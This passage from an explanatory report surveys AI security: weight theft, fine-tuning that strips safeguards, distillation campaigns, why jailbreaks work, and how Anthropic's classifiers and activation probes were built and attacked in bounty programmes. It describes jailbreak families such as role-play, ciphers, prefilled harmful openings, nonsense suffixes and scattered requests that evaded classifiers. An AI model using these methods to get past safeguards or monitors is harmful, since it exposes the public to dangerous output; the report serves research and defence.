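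Much of the hardware is unfinished too. Thiergart and colleagues note that the security features of Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not yet meet their requirements, and that chip makers generally don't design against physical attack. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published a standard for locking weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checks on a model's output that aim only to stretch a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still ranks protecting weights from the strongest attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

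### Fine-tuning through a company's service

Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer uploads examples, the company trains the model on them, and the customer then uses the altered version through the same service. The customer influences the weights but never holds them.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, on only 10 harmful examples made it follow nearly any harmful instruction. The fine-tuning cost less than $0.20. Another group needed 340 examples to remove the safeguards of the stronger GPT-4, according to the review of earlier work in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025).

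A company can screen the examples customers upload, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, but harmless examples can also weaken refusals. The same review describes experiments in which training on general-purpose data partly removed the safeguards. A customer could therefore weaken the safeguards deliberately with data that passes the screening, or accidentally while training the model to work on a help desk.

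A customer who alters a model through the company's fine-tuning service, like someone who steals the weights, can make a lasting change and doesn't have to find a new trick for every request. But the company still runs the customer's altered version, so it can screen inputs and outputs with classifiers, read the logs and delete the model. It could also stop offering fine-tuning.

### Distillation

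Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A rival can also do it without permission, by asking a hosted model many questions and training on the replies. The rival's own model then gains some of the original's abilities, but the rival does not obtain the original's weights.

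In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a large scale. It said they held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax accounting for over 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The companies mostly sought to copy Claude's skill at coding, using tools and reasoning.

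That comes to fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would be normal for a busy programmer. The individual questions were ordinary too. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which looks suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Most of these requests were not jailbreaks, since the model was allowed to answer them, but the companies broke the terms of use and the ban on commercial access from China.

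Some distillation requests come closer to jailbreaks. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes how DeepSeek got models to write out their reasoning step by step, which the providers restrict, and classes this as a jailbreak. The reasoning is valuable to a rival because a new model trained on it learns the method as well as the result.

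Closing accounts had limited effect because the companies bought access from resellers, who replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign companies of using such campaigns to "extract capabilities from American AI models", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They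 said that Moonshot had trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only that June. They also said that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld notes that they presented no direct evidence that the state directed them.

Anthropic says that distilled models are unlikely to retain the original model's safeguards, and Kratsios wrote in his memo, quoted by the security association ASIS, that distillation lets companies "deliberately strip security protocols". Anthropic has a commercial interest here and published no tests of the resulting models, but its claim is plausible. Classifiers are separate systems that a rival can't copy by collecting answers, and a model trained on Claude's replies to coding questions gets few examples of refusals. Unless its new developer adds safeguards, it may then apply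 the general skill it has learned to tasks that Claude would decline.

RAND counts distillation among its 38 attacks on model weights because its study covers mimicry as well as theft. But the defence against distillation looks more like the defence against jailbreaks, because the company has to monitor its own service. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies look for patterns of use that suggest distillation, share information with each other and subtly alter the answers they give to suspects. Companies would not tell the suspects, who would otherwise switch to another account. SecureWorld objects that honest customers who use a service heavily may now wonder whether the company has secretly made their answers worse.

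### Why protecting one does not protect the other

A subscriber could jailbreak a developer's public model even if the developer met every SL5 requirement for its stored weights. The jailbreak is text from a customer, which the service is designed to accept, and the service returns the answer as it would any other. Guards and limits on outgoing data don't prevent this, because the weights never leave the developer's systems. RAND therefore left the misuse of legitimate APIs out of its study.

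Defences against jailbreaks and weight theft don't cover every way of reaching a model. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly used access meant for a contractor to get into Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model on limited release, in April 2026, without a jailbreak or a copy of the weights.

The two problems overlap when a model works inside the company that built it. A jailbroken agent with access to internal systems might help someone steal the weights. RAND's list of attacks includes prompts that cause a system to run an attacker's code, and Thiergart and colleagues want companies to screen all data entering the secure network for attempted jailbreaks. In this setting, resistance to jailbreaks helps protect the weights, but only against one of many ways to steal them.

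Even perfect safeguards on the hosted service would not stop someone who had stolen Fable 5's weights, because they could run a private copy without sending Anthropic any requests to check.

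## Why does safety training fail against some prompts?

Because safety training leaves most of a model's abilities in place, a jailbreak only has to prevent the refusal. By early 2023 users had found many prompts that did this, but nobody had explained systematically why they worked. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, which researchers still use to explain jailbreaks.

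### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

A chat model is trained to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Most prompts don't bring these into conflict, but some jailbreaks deliberately turn them into competing objectives by attaching harmless-looking instructions to a harmful request. The model then can't both follow the instructions and refuse in its usual way. It may follow them because training penalises ignoring harmless instructions. Once it has begun to answer, its training to predict likely text favours continuing over switching abruptly to a refusal.

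Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A large model learns to read ciphers, file formats and little-used languages during pretraining, but safety training probably includes few harmful requests in these forms. The model may therefore be able to answer such a request without having learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods, including controls, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Their 32 harmful requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming (authorised attempts to defeat the safeguards), so the developers had already worked on making their models refuse them. GPT-4 answered 3% of the undisguised requests and Claude answered none. The best combination of methods raised this to 94% for GPT-4, and another combination reached 84% for Claude. For every request, at least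 one method worked on each model. The team then tried its three best methods on 317 requests it had not seen while designing them. At least one of the three succeeded for 96% of these requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

The controls are better evidence for the proposed causes than these totals are. One jailbreak set wording rules that excluded the usual phrases of a refusal, and it worked on 25% of the requests to GPT-4. With the rules reversed, it worked on none. So the content of the instructions mattered, not just the presence of extra text.

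GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure to understand some jailbreaks also supports mismatched generalisation. It could not understand most requests in a certain encoding, so they failed as jailbreaks, while the more capable GPT-4 understood the encoding and answered about a third of them. The same lack of understanding explains some of the failed attacks that Hong and colleagues recorded in newer models. For 20.3% of prompts, their five open-weight models answered the original harmful request but gave no harmful answer after an attack had rewritten it, compared with 4.2% for six models reached through an API.

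Wei and colleagues had no access to the training of GPT-4 or Claude, so they could confirm their explanation only indirectly. They also judged whether an answer was on topic, not whether it was correct. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a prominent hypothesis.

Competing objectives and gaps in what safety training covers account for many of the attack families in Hong and colleagues' review. Role-play prompts such as DAN rely on competing objectives. Obfuscation puts a request into a form that safety training rarely covered. Decomposition splits a harmful task into parts that look harmless separately, and multi-turn attacks spread the task over a conversation. Many-shot attacks fill a long prompt with examples of a model complying. Automated search generates variations of a prompt and keeps the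 ones that come closest to working. Hong and colleagues warn, however, that matching an attack to a weakness doesn't prove that the weakness made the attack succeed.

Developers have since trained their models against the prompts of 2023, and those success rates don't carry over to current models, but the causes seem to remain. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) held the attack fixed on seven models and varied ordinary settings, such as instructions to act as a domain expert or use a casual tone. These changes could make the attack much more or much less successful. A casual tone doesn't change what is dangerous, so the refusals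 evidently depended on more than the content of the request.

### Safety training that changes only the first few words

Researchers can compare an open-weight model's predictions before and after safety training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) did this for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B and found that the training had mainly changed how replies begin. They called this shallow safety alignment.

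Safety training could get most of its effect by making a model likely to begin its reply with a refusal, and changing nothing else. In tests with 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when its replies were made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models can complete a refusal because they have seen many in their pretraining text.

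To see whether it had, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and measured how much the two versions of each model differed in their predictions at each token (a word or piece of a word). They used KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

The chance that a model writes a particular harmful answer is a product of two probabilities:

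P(answer | request) = P(opening | request) × P(rest | request, opening)

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely just by making the model unlikely to begin one. In the extreme case, the model would never begin a harmful answer but would always finish one if something else supplied the opening. The safety-trained Llama was partway to this extreme. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases, and when they supplied 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

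Ordinary training methods do little to change how a model behaves after the first few tokens of its reply. People who write example answers don't write half of a harmful reply and then refuse. When training instead rewards or penalises the model's own replies, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) makes this argument mathematically, proving that under its assumptions the training signal stays concentrated on the early tokens.

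Shallow training would explain several weaknesses that otherwise seem unrelated. Automated searches for nonsense text usually aim only to make an agreeable opening more likely, which is often enough to get a harmful answer. Sampling many replies with unusual settings sometimes produces a different opening by chance. Retraining works quickly because it has little to undo. Six small updates to Llama's weights raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

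Qi and colleagues also tried to remedy this by training Llama further on 256 examples in which a reply starts to comply with a harmful request and then turns into a refusal.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for added text | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varying the sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

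The model lost little general usefulness. But automated search still succeeded about half as often as before, so shallow training can't be the whole explanation. Deliberately retraining the model on harmful examples also still worked.

These were small models by the standards of 2024. Newer models recovered from a bad start more often in a related test. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted a misaligned action into a model's earlier output and checked whether the model continued in the same way. GPT-5.2 avoided doing so in about 94% of cases, compared with about 58% for the older Claude 3 Haiku. The test used misaligned actions rather than answers to harmful requests, so it doesn't directly show that safety training has become deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured depth and found that changing how training examples are presented made the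 suppression of unsafe text about 2.7 times as strong between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer.

Shallowness therefore looks like a reducible result of how developers have usually trained models. However, *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, and proposes that models explicitly assess a request before they begin to answer. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that the evidence comes from selected models and doesn't establish that post-training changes only style.

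### A direction for refusal

As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, which determine whether its reply opens with a refusal. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and researchers often find that moving the point in a particular direction changes one feature of the output, such as its sentiment.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. For each model, they took the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions as a candidate direction. When they erased this direction from the model's activations, the model stopped refusing most harmful requests, and when they added it, the model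 refused harmless ones. For example, one model said it couldn't describe the benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous.

The two experiments together are stronger evidence than either alone. If erasing the direction had stopped refusals by damaging the model in general, adding it should not have produced refusals with plausible reasons. The altered models also kept their abilities. For the largest model in each of five families, scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points, though scores on a fourth test, of truthfulness, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

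The effect of erasing the direction depended on the model and its system prompt. On one set of 159 harmful behaviours, the altered Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% without a system prompt but only 22.6% with its default one. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B.

Erasing a direction requires access to the model's internals, which users of a hosted service don't have. But a prompt can have a similar effect. Arditi and colleagues took a string of nonsense text that jailbroke a small Qwen model and added it to 128 harmful requests. The refusal direction almost disappeared from the activations, which came to resemble those for harmless requests. Random text of the same length did not have this effect. The parts of the model that normally contribute most to refusal had shifted their attention from the request to the nonsense. The experiment tested only one string on one model, so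 it may not explain how other jailbreaks work.

Arditi and colleagues were not sure what the direction represents and suggested it might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. In its review of earlier work, *Minionese* (2026) reports that one group later found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and showed that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. The model then has the information it needs to refuse, but that information no longer affects the reply.

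The "single direction" account was also too simple, because another group covered by the same review found whole families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found distinct directions for them. Pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off, in which refusing more of the harmful requests meant also refusing more of the harmless ones. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that this kind of simple steering works less well when a model reasons step by step before it answers. The 2024 result may therefore describe current reasoning models poorly. Arditi and colleagues had warned that it might not extend to larger or proprietary models.

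### The argument that prompts can always bring a behaviour back

Better training might make refusals deeper and spread them over more of the model's internals. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) argues that this can't be enough to prevent jailbreaks if training only makes an unwanted behaviour rare and doesn't remove it.

They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved (P₋) and one well behaved (P₊):

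P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. Safety training makes α small, but a prompt changes the weights, because the model continues a text the way similar texts continue. Every sentence more typical of the bad component than of the good one shifts weight towards the bad one.

If each sentence of a well-chosen prompt multiplies the odds of the bad component by e^β, the odds grow exponentially with the length of the prompt. Suppose α, the bad component's initial weight, is one in a million and β is 5. Each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148, so three sentences bring them to roughly three to one in favour of the bad component. Making α a thousand times smaller would add fewer than two sentences to the prompt an attacker needs.

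The theorem gives a prompt length, in sentences, that is always enough:

(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

Here ε is how close the model's average behaviour must come to that of the bad component. Further results show that two common defences only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour lengthens it roughly in proportion to the system prompt's own length, while generating n replies and choosing the best-behaved one adds a term that grows with log n.

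The proof assumes three things about the bad component: it has nonzero weight, it remains distinguishable from the good component by at least β on average for each new sentence, and it keeps behaving badly whatever the prompt. The last two assumptions are demanding. Any model's output can be written as a mixture of two components, but not always with one that is so consistently bad.

Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract such components from a real model, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. The behaviours were traits such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. The ordinary safety-trained model began to behave badly after about three sentences of text from the copy, close to what the theory predicted, and a system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. In this experiment, the bad behaviour was about five times as distinguishable in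 the safety-trained model as in one that had only been pretrained. Wolf and colleagues therefore conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem applies only to the model's next sentence. It doesn't prove that a prompt can elicit the long, technically correct answer that someone seeking a weapon would need. It shows that a suitable prompt exists, but an attacker who can't inspect the model still has to find one. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the length of prompts could in principle block the attack. The theorem also doesn't cover a service that monitors requests and closes accounts, or a behaviour that the model can't produce, for example because the developer successfully kept the necessary knowledge out of its training.

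Later impossibility arguments use different mathematics. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) treats safety and usefulness as two exact requirements on the same weights, one for a region of harmful inputs and the other for a region of harmless ones. Under its smoothness assumptions, weights that met the safety requirement would behave the same way on the harmless inputs, and so would fail the usefulness requirement. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) derives limits on AI security from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any system for checking proofs leaves some truths unproved. These results are good reasons to distrust a promise of perfect safety training. But a developer would settle for much less, and the theorems don't show how much work a jailbreak will take.

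### Comparison with altered images

Image recognition had a similar problem long before chatbots. An attacker can make a program misidentify an object it previously recognised by changing the photograph's pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Researchers call these altered images adversarial examples. Programs have surpassed humans on a standard image test for about a decade, but they still make these errors. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) quotes the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's summary of the field: "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

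The best defence known for images is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the model to withstand them. According to Zaremba and colleagues, a leading model trained this way classified 83.9% of ordinary images correctly, and 71% when an attacker could alter each pixel by a very small amount. This is real progress, but it was measured against an attacker held to that strict limit.

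Jailbreaks are harder to test for than attacks that alter an image to trick a model. *Position* (2025), a paper on the state of this research, points out that an altered image is only interesting if it still looks like the original, since turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog doesn't trick the model. Researchers can therefore limit the size of the change and measure success exactly. A jailbreak may use any text, because the model should never produce the harmful answer, whatever the prompt. "Harmful" also has no formal definition, so researchers have to rely on a judge to decide whether a jailbreak succeeded. The worst possible prompt is also harder to search for than the worst change to an image, so a model that passes a test may only have faced weak attacks.

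Jailbreaks also differ from altered images in their aim, which is to get a model to use an ability it already has rather than to cause a mistake. Wei and colleagues note that jailbreaks are often readable and that the same one can work for many requests. These differences make jailbreaks in some ways harder to defend against, and the record with images gives little reason to expect a quick solution. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on detecting misuse of Google's models, still calls adversarial examples an unsolved problem.

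### Does scale help?

Wei and colleagues doubted that increasing model size alone would prevent these failures, although larger models make fewer mistakes on most tasks and might be better at recognising harmful requests. A larger model has the same conflict between its objectives, and safety training has to cover each new ability it gains, such as reading another cipher.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that, without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resist an attack, though more computing overall. Attackers had the advantage at every model size, because a given increase in computing helped them more than it helped the defender. The trends suggested that adversarial training, with enough of it on large models, might eventually give defenders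 the advantage. The study used classification tasks such as detecting spam, which are much simpler than deciding what a chatbot should answer.

How recently a developer trained a model seems to matter more than its size. In the experiment with inserted misaligned actions, Claude 4.5 Haiku avoided continuing them in about 91% of cases, compared with about 76% for the larger but slightly older Claude 4.5 Sonnet. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* attributes the difference to Haiku's more recent safety training.

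Scale can also make a successful jailbreak more useful to the attacker. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaks reduced the test scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 by an average of 33.1%, but those of the more capable Opus 4.6 by only 7.7%.

### Does reasoning before answering help?

Since late 2024, many models have written out a chain of reasoning before they reply. In principle, this extra reasoning can help a model detect that a strangely worded request is harmful. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by letting two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer and measuring how often attacks succeeded.

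Some of the tasks had clear rules. For example, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42. As the model reasoned for longer, the attacker's success rate often fell towards zero, although nobody had trained the model against these attacks. The rate sometimes rose at first, apparently because the model needed a little reasoning to understand what the attacker wanted.

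More reasoning did not reliably help against requests to misuse the model. Attackers could often word a request so that an answer did not clearly break the rules, and human graders often disagreed about such answers too. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, since more time helps a judge apply a clear law but does not make a vague law clearer. A model also can't work out whose code it is by reasoning longer when someone asks it to "find vulnerabilities in my code".

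Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also made small open-weight models harder to attack when the attacker could not see the reasoning, but easier to attack when it was visible. Developers of hosted models often hide the reasoning, but Wu and Xiang note that attackers can sometimes extract it.

The benefit of extra reasoning also depends on the model's earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that it helps most when a model is already robust, and less as attacks differ more from the model's training data. Reasoning thus extends safety training to somewhat less familiar prompts but can't replace it. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) still describes the interaction between jailbreaks and reasoning models as an open question.

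### Does training on attacks help?

Training a model on known jailbreaks works well against those jailbreaks. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, and every role-play prompt that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed, including some that worked on GPT-4. But other methods still got an answer to each of the study's 32 requests. The training also made Claude refuse a harmless request when it came inside one of the role-play prompts.

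Zaremba and colleagues compare this process to "whack-a-mole". Adversarial training requires developers to know what changes an attacker might make, and they can't list every way of rewording a request. Training does offer some protection against attacks that its examples don't cover. Training on Qi and colleagues' 256 examples halved the success of attacks that used nonsense text, even though none of the examples contained any.

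Wei and colleagues suggested building human values into pretraining, rather than adding safety only after the model has acquired its abilities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tried this by adding synthetic text about AI behaviour to the pretraining data, and found that it complemented later safety training with only a marginal effect on general ability. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) also moves safety work into pretraining, but calls deep alignment an open challenge.

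They also recommended that safety mechanisms be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which applies to separate classifiers as much as to training. A filter that can't read an encoded request can't flag it, even if the model behind the filter can read and answer it.

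## What do developers add around the model to stop jailbreaks?

Developers cannot rely on safety training alone, so they add classifiers, monitoring and account rules, and they retrain the classifiers when someone finds a way past them.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic has published the most detail about how it builds its classifiers. The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a plain-English list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. In the paper's example for chemical weapons, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry. Without the harmless list, the classifiers would block many more innocent questions.

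A helpful-only model then writes questions in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to each. Other programs produce more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also generates new attacks from descriptions of jailbreaking techniques. Anthropic adds harmless questions from contractors and fine-tunes two language models as classifiers on the whole collection.

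The input classifier reads the user's message. It also learns to block messages that ask the model to answer in a code. The output classifier estimates, after every token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off as soon as one estimate passes a threshold. What matters is therefore the highest estimate so far:

score after t tokens = max over s ≤ t of p(harmful | first s tokens)

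Training on this maximum alone was unstable because the classifier learned only from the highest-scoring token. Sharma and colleagues therefore first trained on every token's estimate, then gradually shifted to the maximum.

The company can quickly adapt the system to a new danger by editing the written rules and generating new examples, without waiting for real attackers to supply them.

### Two competitions to break them

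The prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for finding security flaws, and 183 actively participated. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000 per report. An automated grader passed an answer if it had at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answers. Participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

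They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports had answers to all ten questions. Nine had more than six answers at half the detail, and none had more than five at full detail. Some of the high scores also overstated the attackers' success, because the attackers had reworded questions until they were nearly harmless or had obtained very long answers that scored points through their length.

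Even the most successful participant got full detail on only six of the ten questions across all reports. Sharma and colleagues argue that this matters for projects with many steps. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a full answer at each of ten steps, and partial answers were worthless, the chance of completing all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They offer this calculation only as an illustration, because real steps vary in difficulty and partial answers have some value.

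The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, too much for a commercial product. To make a usable version, Sharma and colleagues trained smaller classifiers, greatly extended the list of permitted content and reset the thresholds. They tested it with computer-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. With Claude's safety training alone, 86% of these succeeded, and adding the classifiers cut this to 4.4%. (The 86% is high partly because the team had discarded prompts that failed even on a model without safeguards.) Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers increased the computing required by 23.7%.

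Anthropic then opened a version to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline, because the attacker had to supply parts of the final answer. The four shared $55,000. The most successful methods were familiar ones, including ciphers, role-play and harmless substitutes for dangerous words.

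Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack. The grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone building a weapon would have to test the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week. But participants had only a week and modest prizes, and a person who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with people who could not have found it themselves.

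### Reading the whole exchange and the model's activations

Further testing found a weakness in checking inputs and outputs separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got past the input classifier by scattering a forbidden request in harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. Attackers also got past the output classifier by having the model answer in substitute words that meant nothing without the question.

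These disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The difference is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It cost 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers. To save money, the team added a cheaper classifier that screens every exchange first and passes on only the suspicious ones, about 10% of the traffic. The team can tolerate many false alarms from the cheaper classifier because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

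The last step replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations of the model that is writing the answer:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations from all the model's layers at one token, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability. During training, the team averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger the probe. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one of Google's Gemma models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate 377,000 operations per token for a probe and about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

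In the finished system, the probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The system then judges those exchanges by a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier. The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

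| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

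The fall in cost is the best supported of these results. The jailbreak counts are small. Testers found one in 198,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the oldest design's rate, so the difference could be partly luck. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and prizes changed during the series. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals since the first version, from 0.38% to 0.05% of requests. But when the team rebuilt the older design for this comparison, it refused only 0.073% of requests, so the new architecture explains little of the drop.

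Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak of the finished system in about 1,700 hours. None of its jailbreaks got past the third design on all eight questions either, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks of that design, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Anthropic says that probes are harder to fool than other checks, because an attacker can manipulate what a model writes more easily than its internal calculations. That is plausible, but prompts can change those too. In the experiment by Arditi and colleagues, a string of nonsense text almost removed the refusal direction from a small model's activations.

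### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks only 0.1% of the rest.

- Harmful requests blocked: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Harmless requests blocked: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- Share of blocked requests that are harmful: 95 / 10,095 ≈ 0.9%

Harmful requests are so rare that more than 99% of the blocked requests are harmless, even though the classifier makes few mistakes. Halving the false positive rate to 0.05%, the rate of Anthropic's finished system, would still leave about 5,000 harmless requests blocked along with the 95 harmful ones.

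A block is therefore poor evidence against a user, and a company that closed accounts after a single block would mostly punish innocent people. For the same reason, the probe passes flagged exchanges on instead of refusing them. If it refused the 5.5% of traffic it flags, it would turn away 550,000 of the 10 million requests.

The five harmful requests that get through may also understate the danger, because attackers try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that blocks one wording will usually block similar ones, but repeated attempts still raise the attacker's chance of success.

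### Fable 5's four categories and its safety margin

The classifiers for weapons cover subjects that few customers ask about. Cybersecurity requests are much harder to screen, because professionals make dangerous-looking requests every day. Anthropic therefore sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories, according to how much more an answer would help attackers than defenders.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers are meant to do |
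|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-ins to test security, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
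| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs, teaching | Allow |

The distinctions between categories are narrow. For example, taking malicious software apart to see how it works is classed as benign, but debugging it is prohibited. Anthropic admits that defenders regularly do some of the prohibited activities, such as testing whether an intruder could evade security software, and expects to move activities between categories.

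Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign requests. Suppose that, in the example of 10 million requests, Anthropic widened the margin by setting a stricter threshold, which caught 99 harmful requests instead of 95 but raised the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. It would block four more harmful requests and about 90,000 more harmless ones. That could be worthwhile if the four might help someone start an epidemic, but it plainly isn't if they are routine hacking questions.

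The margin also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks, which get past the threshold but not as far as clearly harmful requests.

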